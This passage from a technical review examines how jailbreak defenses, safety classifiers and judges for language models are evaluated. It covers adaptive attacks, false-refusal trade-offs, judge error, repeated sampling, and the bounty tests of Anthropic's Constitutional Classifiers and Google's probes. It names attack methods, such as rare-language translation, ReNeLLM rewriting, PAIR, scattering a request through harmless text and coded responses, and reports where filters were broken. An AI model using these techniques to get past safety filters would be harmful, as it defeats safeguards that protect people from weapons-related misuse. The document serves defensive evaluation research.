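| Qwen, spotlighting | 40% | 24% |
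| Qwen, layered | 71% | 39% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 63% | 66% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 68% | 34% |
| Llama, layered | 82% | 75% |

Bayoumi and colleagues write that, on Qwen, the static test shows "roughly three times more protection" than the defenses really provide. That figure seems to be based on how much the ASR rose under adaptive attack with the defenses in place, but the ASR also more than doubled without them. Relative to the undefended model, the static test overstated the cut by less than a factor of two. In percentage points, the layered defense lowered the ASR more under adaptive attack (29.3 points) than in the static test (24.3 points). The relative cut is smaller under adaptive attack partly because ten attempts push every success rate toward 100%. Readers can make these comparisons only if a paper reports the ASR with and without the defense for both tests.

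A worse error is to change the attacker and the defense at the same time. Comparing the 45.0% with the undefended static rate of 34.0% would suggest that the layered defense made Qwen easier to jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues come close to making this error in their evaluation of a monitor that analyzes whole conversations. They tested it only on attacks spread over four messages, where the average ASR was 42.1%, and their results table lists this as 28.8 points worse than the undefended rate for single-message attacks. They caution in a note that the two kinds of attack are not comparable, but they do not report the undefended models' ASR on the four-message attacks, so readers cannot tell whether the monitor reduced it.

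Most of the adaptive attacker's advantage on Qwen came from having more attempts. In a separate run on 100 requests, Bayoumi and colleagues hid the responses from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. The attacker succeeded on 70 requests with no defense and 41 with the layered defense, compared with 72 and 48 when it could read the responses. In the static test, the attacks had succeeded on 33 and 11. A team without an adaptive attacker could therefore learn a lot by trying ten different prompts per request, with and without the defense.

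### Missing alternatives

The static test compared the layered defense with eight others, but five of them, including spotlighting, come from research on prompt injection. Outperforming such methods is weak evidence that a jailbreak defense works. Three of the five gave Qwen no protection. One appends a fake reply saying that the task is complete, which makes little sense when the user's whole message is the attack.

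The comparison with the team's own first design is more informative. In that design, a classifier screened each request, and only those it judged risky received protection. It judged 116 of the 300 harmful requests to be safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The full system had a static ASR of 26.3% on Qwen, worse than the 20.3% for spotlighting alone, which was one of its components, and the researchers abandoned the design.

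The researchers did not test the output check alone, although it may be the most useful part of the final design. They judged the responses that the check had blocked and estimated that the prompt changes alone would have given a static ASR of 18.3% on Qwen and 6.0% on Llama. The output check lowered these to 9.7% and 4.0%. It caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Used alone, it might have kept much of the protection with fewer false refusals, and the researchers themselves write that such a configuration seems possible.

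On Llama, the self-reminder is a simple baseline for the layered defense. Its adaptive ASR was only 4.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance, and it avoids the extra computation of the output check. Prompt-based defenses should therefore be compared with a simple baseline, as should probes, which barely outperformed a word counter on familiar data.

### Unequal false refusals

The static test put only two defenses in the wrong order, the self-reminder and spotlighting on Llama. Spotlighting had the lower static ASR (7.0% versus 8.0%) but the higher adaptive ASR (31.3% versus 16.3%).

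But the self-reminder also made Llama refuse 22.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 13.6% with spotlighting and 8.0% with no defense. Some of its advantage may therefore come from making the model more cautious in general. Bayoumi and colleagues instead propose that an attacker can more easily argue a model out of treating a message as data than out of a safety obligation. On Qwen, the two defenses had similar false refusal rates, and their adaptive ASRs did not differ significantly. These results fit the first explanation better, but two models are too few to settle the question.

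The researchers also calculate how many points of adaptive ASR each defense removes per additional point of false refusals. On Qwen, the self-reminder removes 11.7, spotlighting 6.3 and the layered defense 2.9. The 11.7 is very uncertain because the self-reminder added only three refusals among 250 prompts. They do not report the ratios for Llama, but the same calculation gives 2.1, 2.9 and 2.0, so spotlighting has the highest ratio on that model.

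They argue that the layered defense does not achieve its low ASR by refusing more, because refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts hardly changed. This is not convincing, because the undefended models already refused 88.5% and 96.5% of those prompts, which left little room for an increase, and false refusals doubled on Qwen and more than tripled on Llama. XSTest is deliberately difficult, though, so all these rates would be lower with ordinary users.

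Wang, Ji and colleagues give an example of the same problem with a filter. They used the classifier WildGuard in two ways on Llama 3. When it checked prompts, the average ASR was 14.3%, and it flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench. When it checked responses, the ASR was 15.8%, but it flagged fewer than 5%. A comparison of ASRs alone would favor the first setup, but many companies would prefer the second.

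A fairer comparison holds the false refusal rate equal. For a filter, the tester can match thresholds, as Fomin did for probes. An added instruction has no threshold, but the tester can try several wordings and compare the ones that have similar false refusal rates.

### Fifteen defenses under the same conditions

Luo and Han designed CASCADE to make comparisons fairer by giving attacks of the same type the same number of queries. They chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models and ran them against defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. These are old models, but attacks succeed on them often enough to reveal differences between defenses. In pilot runs on the strongest commercial models, almost every attack failed.

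For each attack, they calculated the percentage by which a defense reduced the ASR, then averaged these cuts. They measured response quality on ordinary instructions with three other models. The results include these:

| Defense | Extra model | Average cut in ASR | Change in response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPP, an optimized suffix | None | 2.1% | −7.1% |
| RPO, an optimized suffix | None | 2.2% | −16.3% |
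| Examples of refusals in the prompt | None | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Self-reminder | None | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 on prompts | 86 million parameters | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 7 billion | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard on prompts | 7.1 billion | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard on responses | 8 billion | 15.8% | −7.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 on responses | 8 billion | 67.0% | −4.1% |

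The hand-written self-reminder did much better than the two suffixes found by automated search. Those suffixes might do better on the models their designers optimized them for, but a paper proposing such a suffix should include the self-reminder as a baseline. Size is a poor guide to how well a filter works, since PromptGuard 2 cut the ASR far more than a filter about 90 times larger. The table also suggests that Bayoumi and colleagues should have compared their output check with an existing filter such as Llama Guard 3, which anyone can download and use without training.

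The defenses worked much better against some attacks than others. With PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard together, two of the five attacks never succeeded and two others succeeded on at most 10% of requests. But ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewrites and disguises the request, still succeeded on 43% of requests to Vicuna and 57% to GPT-3.5. An attacker would soon settle on ReNeLLM, so those figures describe the risk better than the average reduction of 86.7%.

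Luo and Han then tested their recommended combinations on two newer models with 200 HarmBench requests. On GPT-5.4 mini, the same pair of filters cut the ASR by 90.4% and refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. A larger combination, with two filters on prompts and two on responses, cut the ASR by 92.3% but refused 8.0% of the safe prompts. Response quality fell by 6.3% with the pair and 1.9% with the larger combination. Luo and Han recommend the larger combination for applications where usefulness matters most. The two measures of usefulness rank the two combinations in opposite order, so a paper that reported only one measure could make either combination look better.

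CASCADE is better controlled than most comparisons, but it does not compare defenses at equal rates of false refusal. It also chose its attacks using undefended models, so it may have missed attacks that exploit a particular defense. The paper acknowledges this and explains that choosing attacks against each defense could look like cherry-picking.

### When most alarms are false

Many tests contain a far larger share of attacks than a real service would receive. This hardly matters for the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, but it has a large effect on precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

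Precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, D the share of jailbreaks that the filter catches, and F the share of harmless prompts that it flags.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of jailbreaks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak. Out of a million prompts, the filter catches 99 of the 100 jailbreaks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. About 1% of its alarms (99 of 10,098) are therefore correct. On a test with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. In their catalogue, Arp and colleagues call overlooking this difference the base rate fallacy.

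Many published tests have this imbalance. OpenAI tested a jailbreak check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With GPT-5 as the detector, precision was 99.3% at a setting that caught 95% of attacks, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, precision at that setting would be about 1.4%. Work on prompt injection has the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. If 2% of sessions were attacks, one of the paper's own detectors, with a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

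Precision also depends on which harmless prompts a service receives. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained a prompt injection detector that flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in its standard test, but 31% of harmless prompts on security topics from public sources. At the threshold tuned on standard data, the detector's precision was 89% when one prompt in ten was an attack and 7% when one in a thousand was. Precision would probably be even lower in a service for security professionals.

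A filter with low precision can still be useful. The hypothetical filter stops 99 of every 100 jailbreaks, and a company may accept refusing 1% of harmless prompts to achieve that. But if the company suspended a user after every alarm, it would punish about 100 innocent users for each attacker. It could instead use the alarm to trigger a slower and more accurate check.

Lower false-alarm rates help a great deal. With the same detection rate and the same share of jailbreaks, precision changes as follows:

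| Harmless prompts flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 50% |

Some researchers now test at fixed, low false-alarm rates. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, uses 1%, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses 0.1% on real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

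## How judges and attempt counts change the result

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how a team judges responses and how many attempts it allows, so it can be misleading even when the baseline is fair and the attack is strong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026), measures both effects. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results with three judges. They tested no defenses, but the same problems affect any test of a defense.

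### Three judges for the same attacks

- The keyword judge counts a request as a success if any response to it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- The classifier gives a response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5. Other researchers had trained it on people's preferences between pairs of responses.
- The graded judge is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which rates how specific and convincing a response is. It also counts scores above 0.5.

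These are the ASRs, averaged over the three models:

| Attack | Responses per request | Keyword judge | Classifier | Graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
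| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| None (plain request) | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first with the keyword judge and last with the graded judge. It translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translates the responses back into English. The researchers read one selected response from Vicuna for each of 50 requests. Of these responses, 31 only translated the request into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task. The keyword judge counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, although the attacker learns nothing from it.

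The keyword judge also makes the opposite mistake and can miss a successful attack when a model apologizes but then answers anyway. On Vicuna, the graded judge found a successful response to all 50 persuasion requests, while the keyword judge found one for only 46. Every response to the other four requests must have contained a refusal phrase, including those the graded judge counted as successful.

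Nguyen and colleagues did not check the graded judge against human labels, so its figures can't be treated as ground truth either. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR, which may have favored those attacks. The paper does not fully specify which responses each judge received when an attack produced several, so some of the gaps may come from how responses were selected. The translation result is the most reliable because people read the responses.

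### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

The graded judge follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). One of the cases that motivated the benchmark was also a translation attack. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full responses were generally vacuous or incoherent.

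Their judge is a language model. It decides whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response with the lowest rating on both scales.

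To test the judge, five people rated 1,361 responses to various jailbreaks. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the average human rating by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both within 0.02. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put the less useful jailbreaks first. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85.

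Souly and colleagues suspected that so many jailbreaks produce useless responses because a prompt strange enough to get past a refusal also makes the model less capable. To test this, they sent 37 kinds of jailbreak to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in its scores would reflect lost ability rather than refusal. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce performance the most.

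### How far judges disagree

Later tests found larger errors, even in judges that had done well before. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, leaving out obvious refusals because most judges handle those correctly. People labeled a response as a success only if it understood the request and answered it completely. By this standard 22% were successes. The last column below follows from the published error rates:

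| Judge | Successes found | Correct when it reports a success | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method based on Llama Guard | 0% | – | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 26% | 69% | 8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 85% | 53% | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 99% | 24% | 92% |

A paper could have reported almost any ASR for these responses, depending on the judge it used. The Llama Guard judge labeled none of the responses as successful attacks, yet it classified 78% of them correctly because most of the attacks had failed. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge.

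The paper's own judge agreed with the labels 97% of the time, but it was built around the same definition of success as the labels. That definition is strict and counts a partial answer as a failure, which also explains some of the apparent false alarms.

StrongREJECT missed about three quarters of the successes here, although it showed almost no bias when its designers tested it with the same grading model. Llama Guard's results vary in a similar way. Xu and colleagues found that the ASR it measured differed from the human figure by only 8.3 percentage points, and that it agreed with other judges almost as well as people did. Their most accurate judge, a team of several language models, came within 0.34 points of the human figure but took 47 times as long. A small difference in ASR can hide errors, since ten missed jailbreaks and ten false alarms cancel out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also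 reports that judges validated on one model's responses do worse on responses from other models and defenses.

On the same set of responses, one judge may overcount successful jailbreaks while another undercounts them. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a dedicated classifier found 97% of the successful jailbreaks among 596 human-labeled responses, but about one in six of the successes it reported was a false alarm. Three general chat models raised few false alarms but found only 6% to 65% of the successes.

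One remedy is to give the judge a checklist for each request. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak papers and found that keyword matching was the most common way to judge responses and the most prone to error. They wrote guidelines for 200 harmful questions, listing an average of 4.3 points that a useful answer to each would have to contain. The judge only checks which points appear, which reduced the variance between judge models by at least 76%. Judges can still agree on a wrong score if the checklist is bad, but six experts reviewed the guidelines.

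### What judge errors do to a defense

Let α be the true ASR, s the share of successful jailbreaks that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is:

Reported ASR = sα + f(1 − α)

Suppose a defense lowers the true ASR from 60% to 10%. If a lenient judge recognizes every success but counts 60% of failures as successes, the measured ASR would fall from 84% to 64%. The defense would appear to stop about a quarter of the successful attacks, when it actually stops five sixths of them.

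A judge that misses harmful answers can make a useless defense look good. If it detects only 20% of successful attacks and has no false positives, a true attack success rate of 60% appears as 12%. Testing the undefended model with the same judge would also give 12%, which would show that the defense did nothing.

A judge can become less accurate when a defense changes how responses look. Suppose 60% of attacks succeed with or without a safety instruction, but the instruction makes the model apologize before it answers, and the judge then recognizes only 20% of successes instead of 90%. The reported attack success rate would fall from 54% to 12%, although the defense stopped no attacks. The opposite error can happen with circuit breakers, because a keyword judge that looks for refusal phrases would count their gibberish as a success.

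A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still misstate the difference between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. The measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The paper also cites real results from an attack paper, where a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

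If a team knows s and f, it can estimate the true rate by solving the formula for α:

α = (Reported ASR − f) / (s − f)

A team has to measure s and f separately for the defended and undefended models, and preferably for each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak papers rarely assess a judge separately for each model.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

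P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The same attack can therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% or 60%, depending on whether the tester allows one attempt or 90.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. A model set to give the same response every time violates this, since 90 identical attempts are no better than one. So does an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and may do better than the formula predicts. The formula also applies to one request at a time. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of succeeding per attempt, about 60 of them will succeed within 90 attempts each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average chance is still 1%, but the ASR after 90 attempts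 is only 1% instead of about 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2 when they varied settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. The single-attempt ASR stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR for 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes and its errors are independent, about 39% of requests will have at least one recorded success after 50 attempts each, even if no attack works.

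Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times, without any jailbreak and at Ollama's default temperature. With a single attempt, the ASR had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 attempts, it was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the graded judge. An informal reading of the responses gave about 42%. The 100% is misleading because some responses were incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase. But the other figures suggest that an ordinary user could get harmful answers to many of these requests by repeating them. The researchers think safety training may make harmful responses unlikely without ruling them out.

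They also showed that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 responses, while DeepInception had an ASR of 32% with one. When both were limited to five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. This limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

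The same thing could happen in a comparison of defenses if one team allows a single attempt and another allows ten. The ten-attempt results for the layered defense showed that repetition alone can account for most of an adaptive attacker's advantage.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure what it is supposed to measure (measurement validity).

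One incoherent comparison comes from a paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation varied the settings that control randomness, sampled 392 responses per request, and selected the best, while GCG got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the two figures do not show which attack is better.

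Plain repetition is a necessary baseline for any attack that uses many attempts. One study sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 at a high temperature, repeated each request 50 times, and got an attack success rate of 83%. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate.

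The 160 requests also illustrate a failure of measurement validity. Many were hardly harmful, so a defense that made the model refuse them would lower the ASR without making anyone safer. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

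A comparison in *GuidedBench* has a similar problem. The paper reports that some attacks previously credited with an ASR above 90% now reach about 30% at best. However, its ASR is the average share of checklist points that responses cover, so a response that covers half the points counts as half a success. The 30% is also an average over five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Older judges probably overstated these attacks' success, but the difference between the two figures does not measure by how much they did so.

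### What 50 requests can show

Suppose a defense stops all 50 attacks in a test. The true ASR need not be zero, because the next 50 requests might include some that succeed. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with the result. For zero successes in n requests, it runs from 0 to

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

If a defense blocks all 50 attacks in a test, the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate still extends to 3.84 / 53.84, or about 7%. With 300 attacks, the upper limit would be 1.3%. If 5 of 50 attacks get past one defense and 2 of 50 get past another, the intervals are roughly 4% to 21% and 1% to 13%, so the test does not show which defense is better. Even with StrongREJECT's 313 requests, Souly and colleagues calculate a worst-case error of about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, at 90% confidence.

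If a defense is tested on 50 requests with one attempt each and no attack succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to about 7%. That limit applies only to single attempts. If every request had a 7% chance of succeeding per attempt, an attacker with ten independent attempts at each would succeed on about half of the requests. The test result is therefore compatible with a defense that often fails against a persistent user.

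Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that any of their differences are statistically significant. They did not repeat the complete experiment, and some of their 50 requests overlap, including three about breaking into government databases. The gap for translation attacks, 144 successes in 150 cases against 4, is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps of a few points between other attacks may be due to chance. The results also come from three small models and may not carry over to the systems that companies deploy.

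A confidence interval applies only to attacks like those in the test. It does not account for judge errors or for an attacker who changes methods. For example, testing a perplexity filter on more GCG prompts would narrow the interval but would not show that PAIR gets past the filter.

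## Constitutional Classifiers and the testing of deployed safeguards

A company can pay many people to try to break a defense, which tests it against attackers who choose their own methods. Anthropic did this with Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced.

The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in one field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only a few questions would be much less useful.

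### How the classifiers work

The input classifier reads the prompt before the model responds. The output classifier reads the response as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. The output classifier does not receive the prompt, so Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block requests for coded answers.

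Both classifiers are language models trained mostly on synthetic text. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model without safety training then wrote prompts and responses of each kind, which the team had translated, rephrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques. Because one process produced both harmful and harmless examples, the classifiers had fewer chances to learn the shortcuts that misled probes trained on mismatched datasets. Some shortcuts may have remained, since the team also added harmless prompts from contractors.

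### The paid attack on the prototype

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, or programs that pay outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The attackers knew the system's design. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

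A language model graded each response against a checklist for that question, drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. A response passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical unrestricted answer. For most of the program, attackers could resubmit once after learning which responses had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unrestricted answer, no report passed on more than five. The most successful attacker passed on six questions across all reports combined.

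Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours. That calculation counts every hour equally, although an expert is more likely than a beginner to find a jailbreak in an hour of work.

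The judge was easier to exploit than the classifiers. Many of the best reports earned points with very long responses or with questions reworded until they were barely harmful, which made the defense look weaker than it was. Another decision made it look stronger than it was. The team discounted one apparent universal jailbreak because a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the response. This was reasonable in a test of the classifier, but an attacker would have benefited from the error.

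The largest problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the paper reports and calls impractical. The result therefore shows that a very cautious filter can resist determined people for two months, but not whether a filter practical enough to deploy could do the same.

### A different system for the cost figures

The low overhead figures in the same paper come from a later system with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. Human red-teamers did not test that system for the paper.

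| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | 183 people using any method | About 10,000 generated prompts |
| A response counts if it has | Half the score of an unrestricted answer | A quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, at least two of them harmful |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | ASR of 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers |
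| Effect on real traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

The later system also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The abstract distinguishes the two systems, but a reader could easily assume that the first system's result from human testing and the second's refusal rate describe the same system.

The automated test was better than most static evaluations. The team dropped prompts that failed against a model without safety training, so the 86% baseline left plenty of room for improvement. It also reserved 5,681 prompts built with techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, some of them designed to get past classifiers. But Anthropic wrote all the prompts, and none were adapted to the finished system. The team also set the blocking thresholds to catch as many prompts as possible in its jailbreak dataset. That dataset appears to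 have included the reserved prompts, which would be biased parameter selection.

Refusals increased by about 19 across the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

A further experiment shows why the undefended baseline matters. On a sample of prompts from the bounty program, the prototype's two classifiers lowered the ASR from 14% to 0.5%, but the ASR was only 16% even against a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so most of the prompts no longer drew harmful answers from any model.

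### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report on the challenge, nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

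Anthropic counts 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, excluding everyone who failed the first question. Including them raises the totals to 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours. One could therefore put the effort behind one universal jailbreak at about 3,700 hours or at more than 10,000, and neither figure measures how long the winning team worked.

Some conditions favored the attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether a response was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have updated them or investigated users who kept setting them off. Other conditions favored the defense, since a week is short and Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed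 only 0.26% of its verdicts.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic kept attacking the older design and found two weaknesses, which Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and others made the response look harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

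The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation. This took more compute, so the team put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, a probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

Paid attackers tried to jailbreak four systems. An attack counted as a high-risk break if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer.

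| System | Attack queries | High-risk breaks | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were few breaks. If the final system were as easy to break per query as the older design, a test of this size would still yield at most one break about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty payments partway through.

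The refusal rate needs a similar correction. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore does not come from the new design. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

Participants in the paid bounty program spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one for the third system either, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure of 100 or more participants to find a universal jailbreak is therefore not reliable evidence that a few experts would also fail.

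The team also ran a static test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It sensibly used only exchanges from people whose attempts had never entered the training data, so that no one's habits appeared in both the training and test sets. The team then used the test results to choose the relative weights of the probe and the larger classifier. This probably mattered little, because equal weights did almost as well.

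Anthropic chose the questions, built the judges and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. It published the constitution and much of the method, but withheld some details for security. Outsiders can attack the product, as they did in the challenge, but they cannot rerun the comparison in the table. The results cover only weapons questions, not other harmful requests such as help with fraud.

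### Google's test for unfamiliar input

Google DeepMind focused on a different risk, that a classifier fails when the kind of input changes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used their findings when it added probes to its Gemini models.

All their test sets differed deliberately from the training data, an idea related to leaving out a whole dataset. Most of the probes learned from short prompts and conversations only. The team then tested them on very long prompts, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of computer code. These are some of the results, including a version of Gemini that simply received instructions to classify each prompt:

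| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
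| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score, much as a windowed perplexity filter does. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

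The error in the last column weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real users are harmless. That is a defensible choice for a company, but the resulting number can hide a high miss rate. The attention probe's error was only 3.53%, although it missed seven of every eight long attacks.

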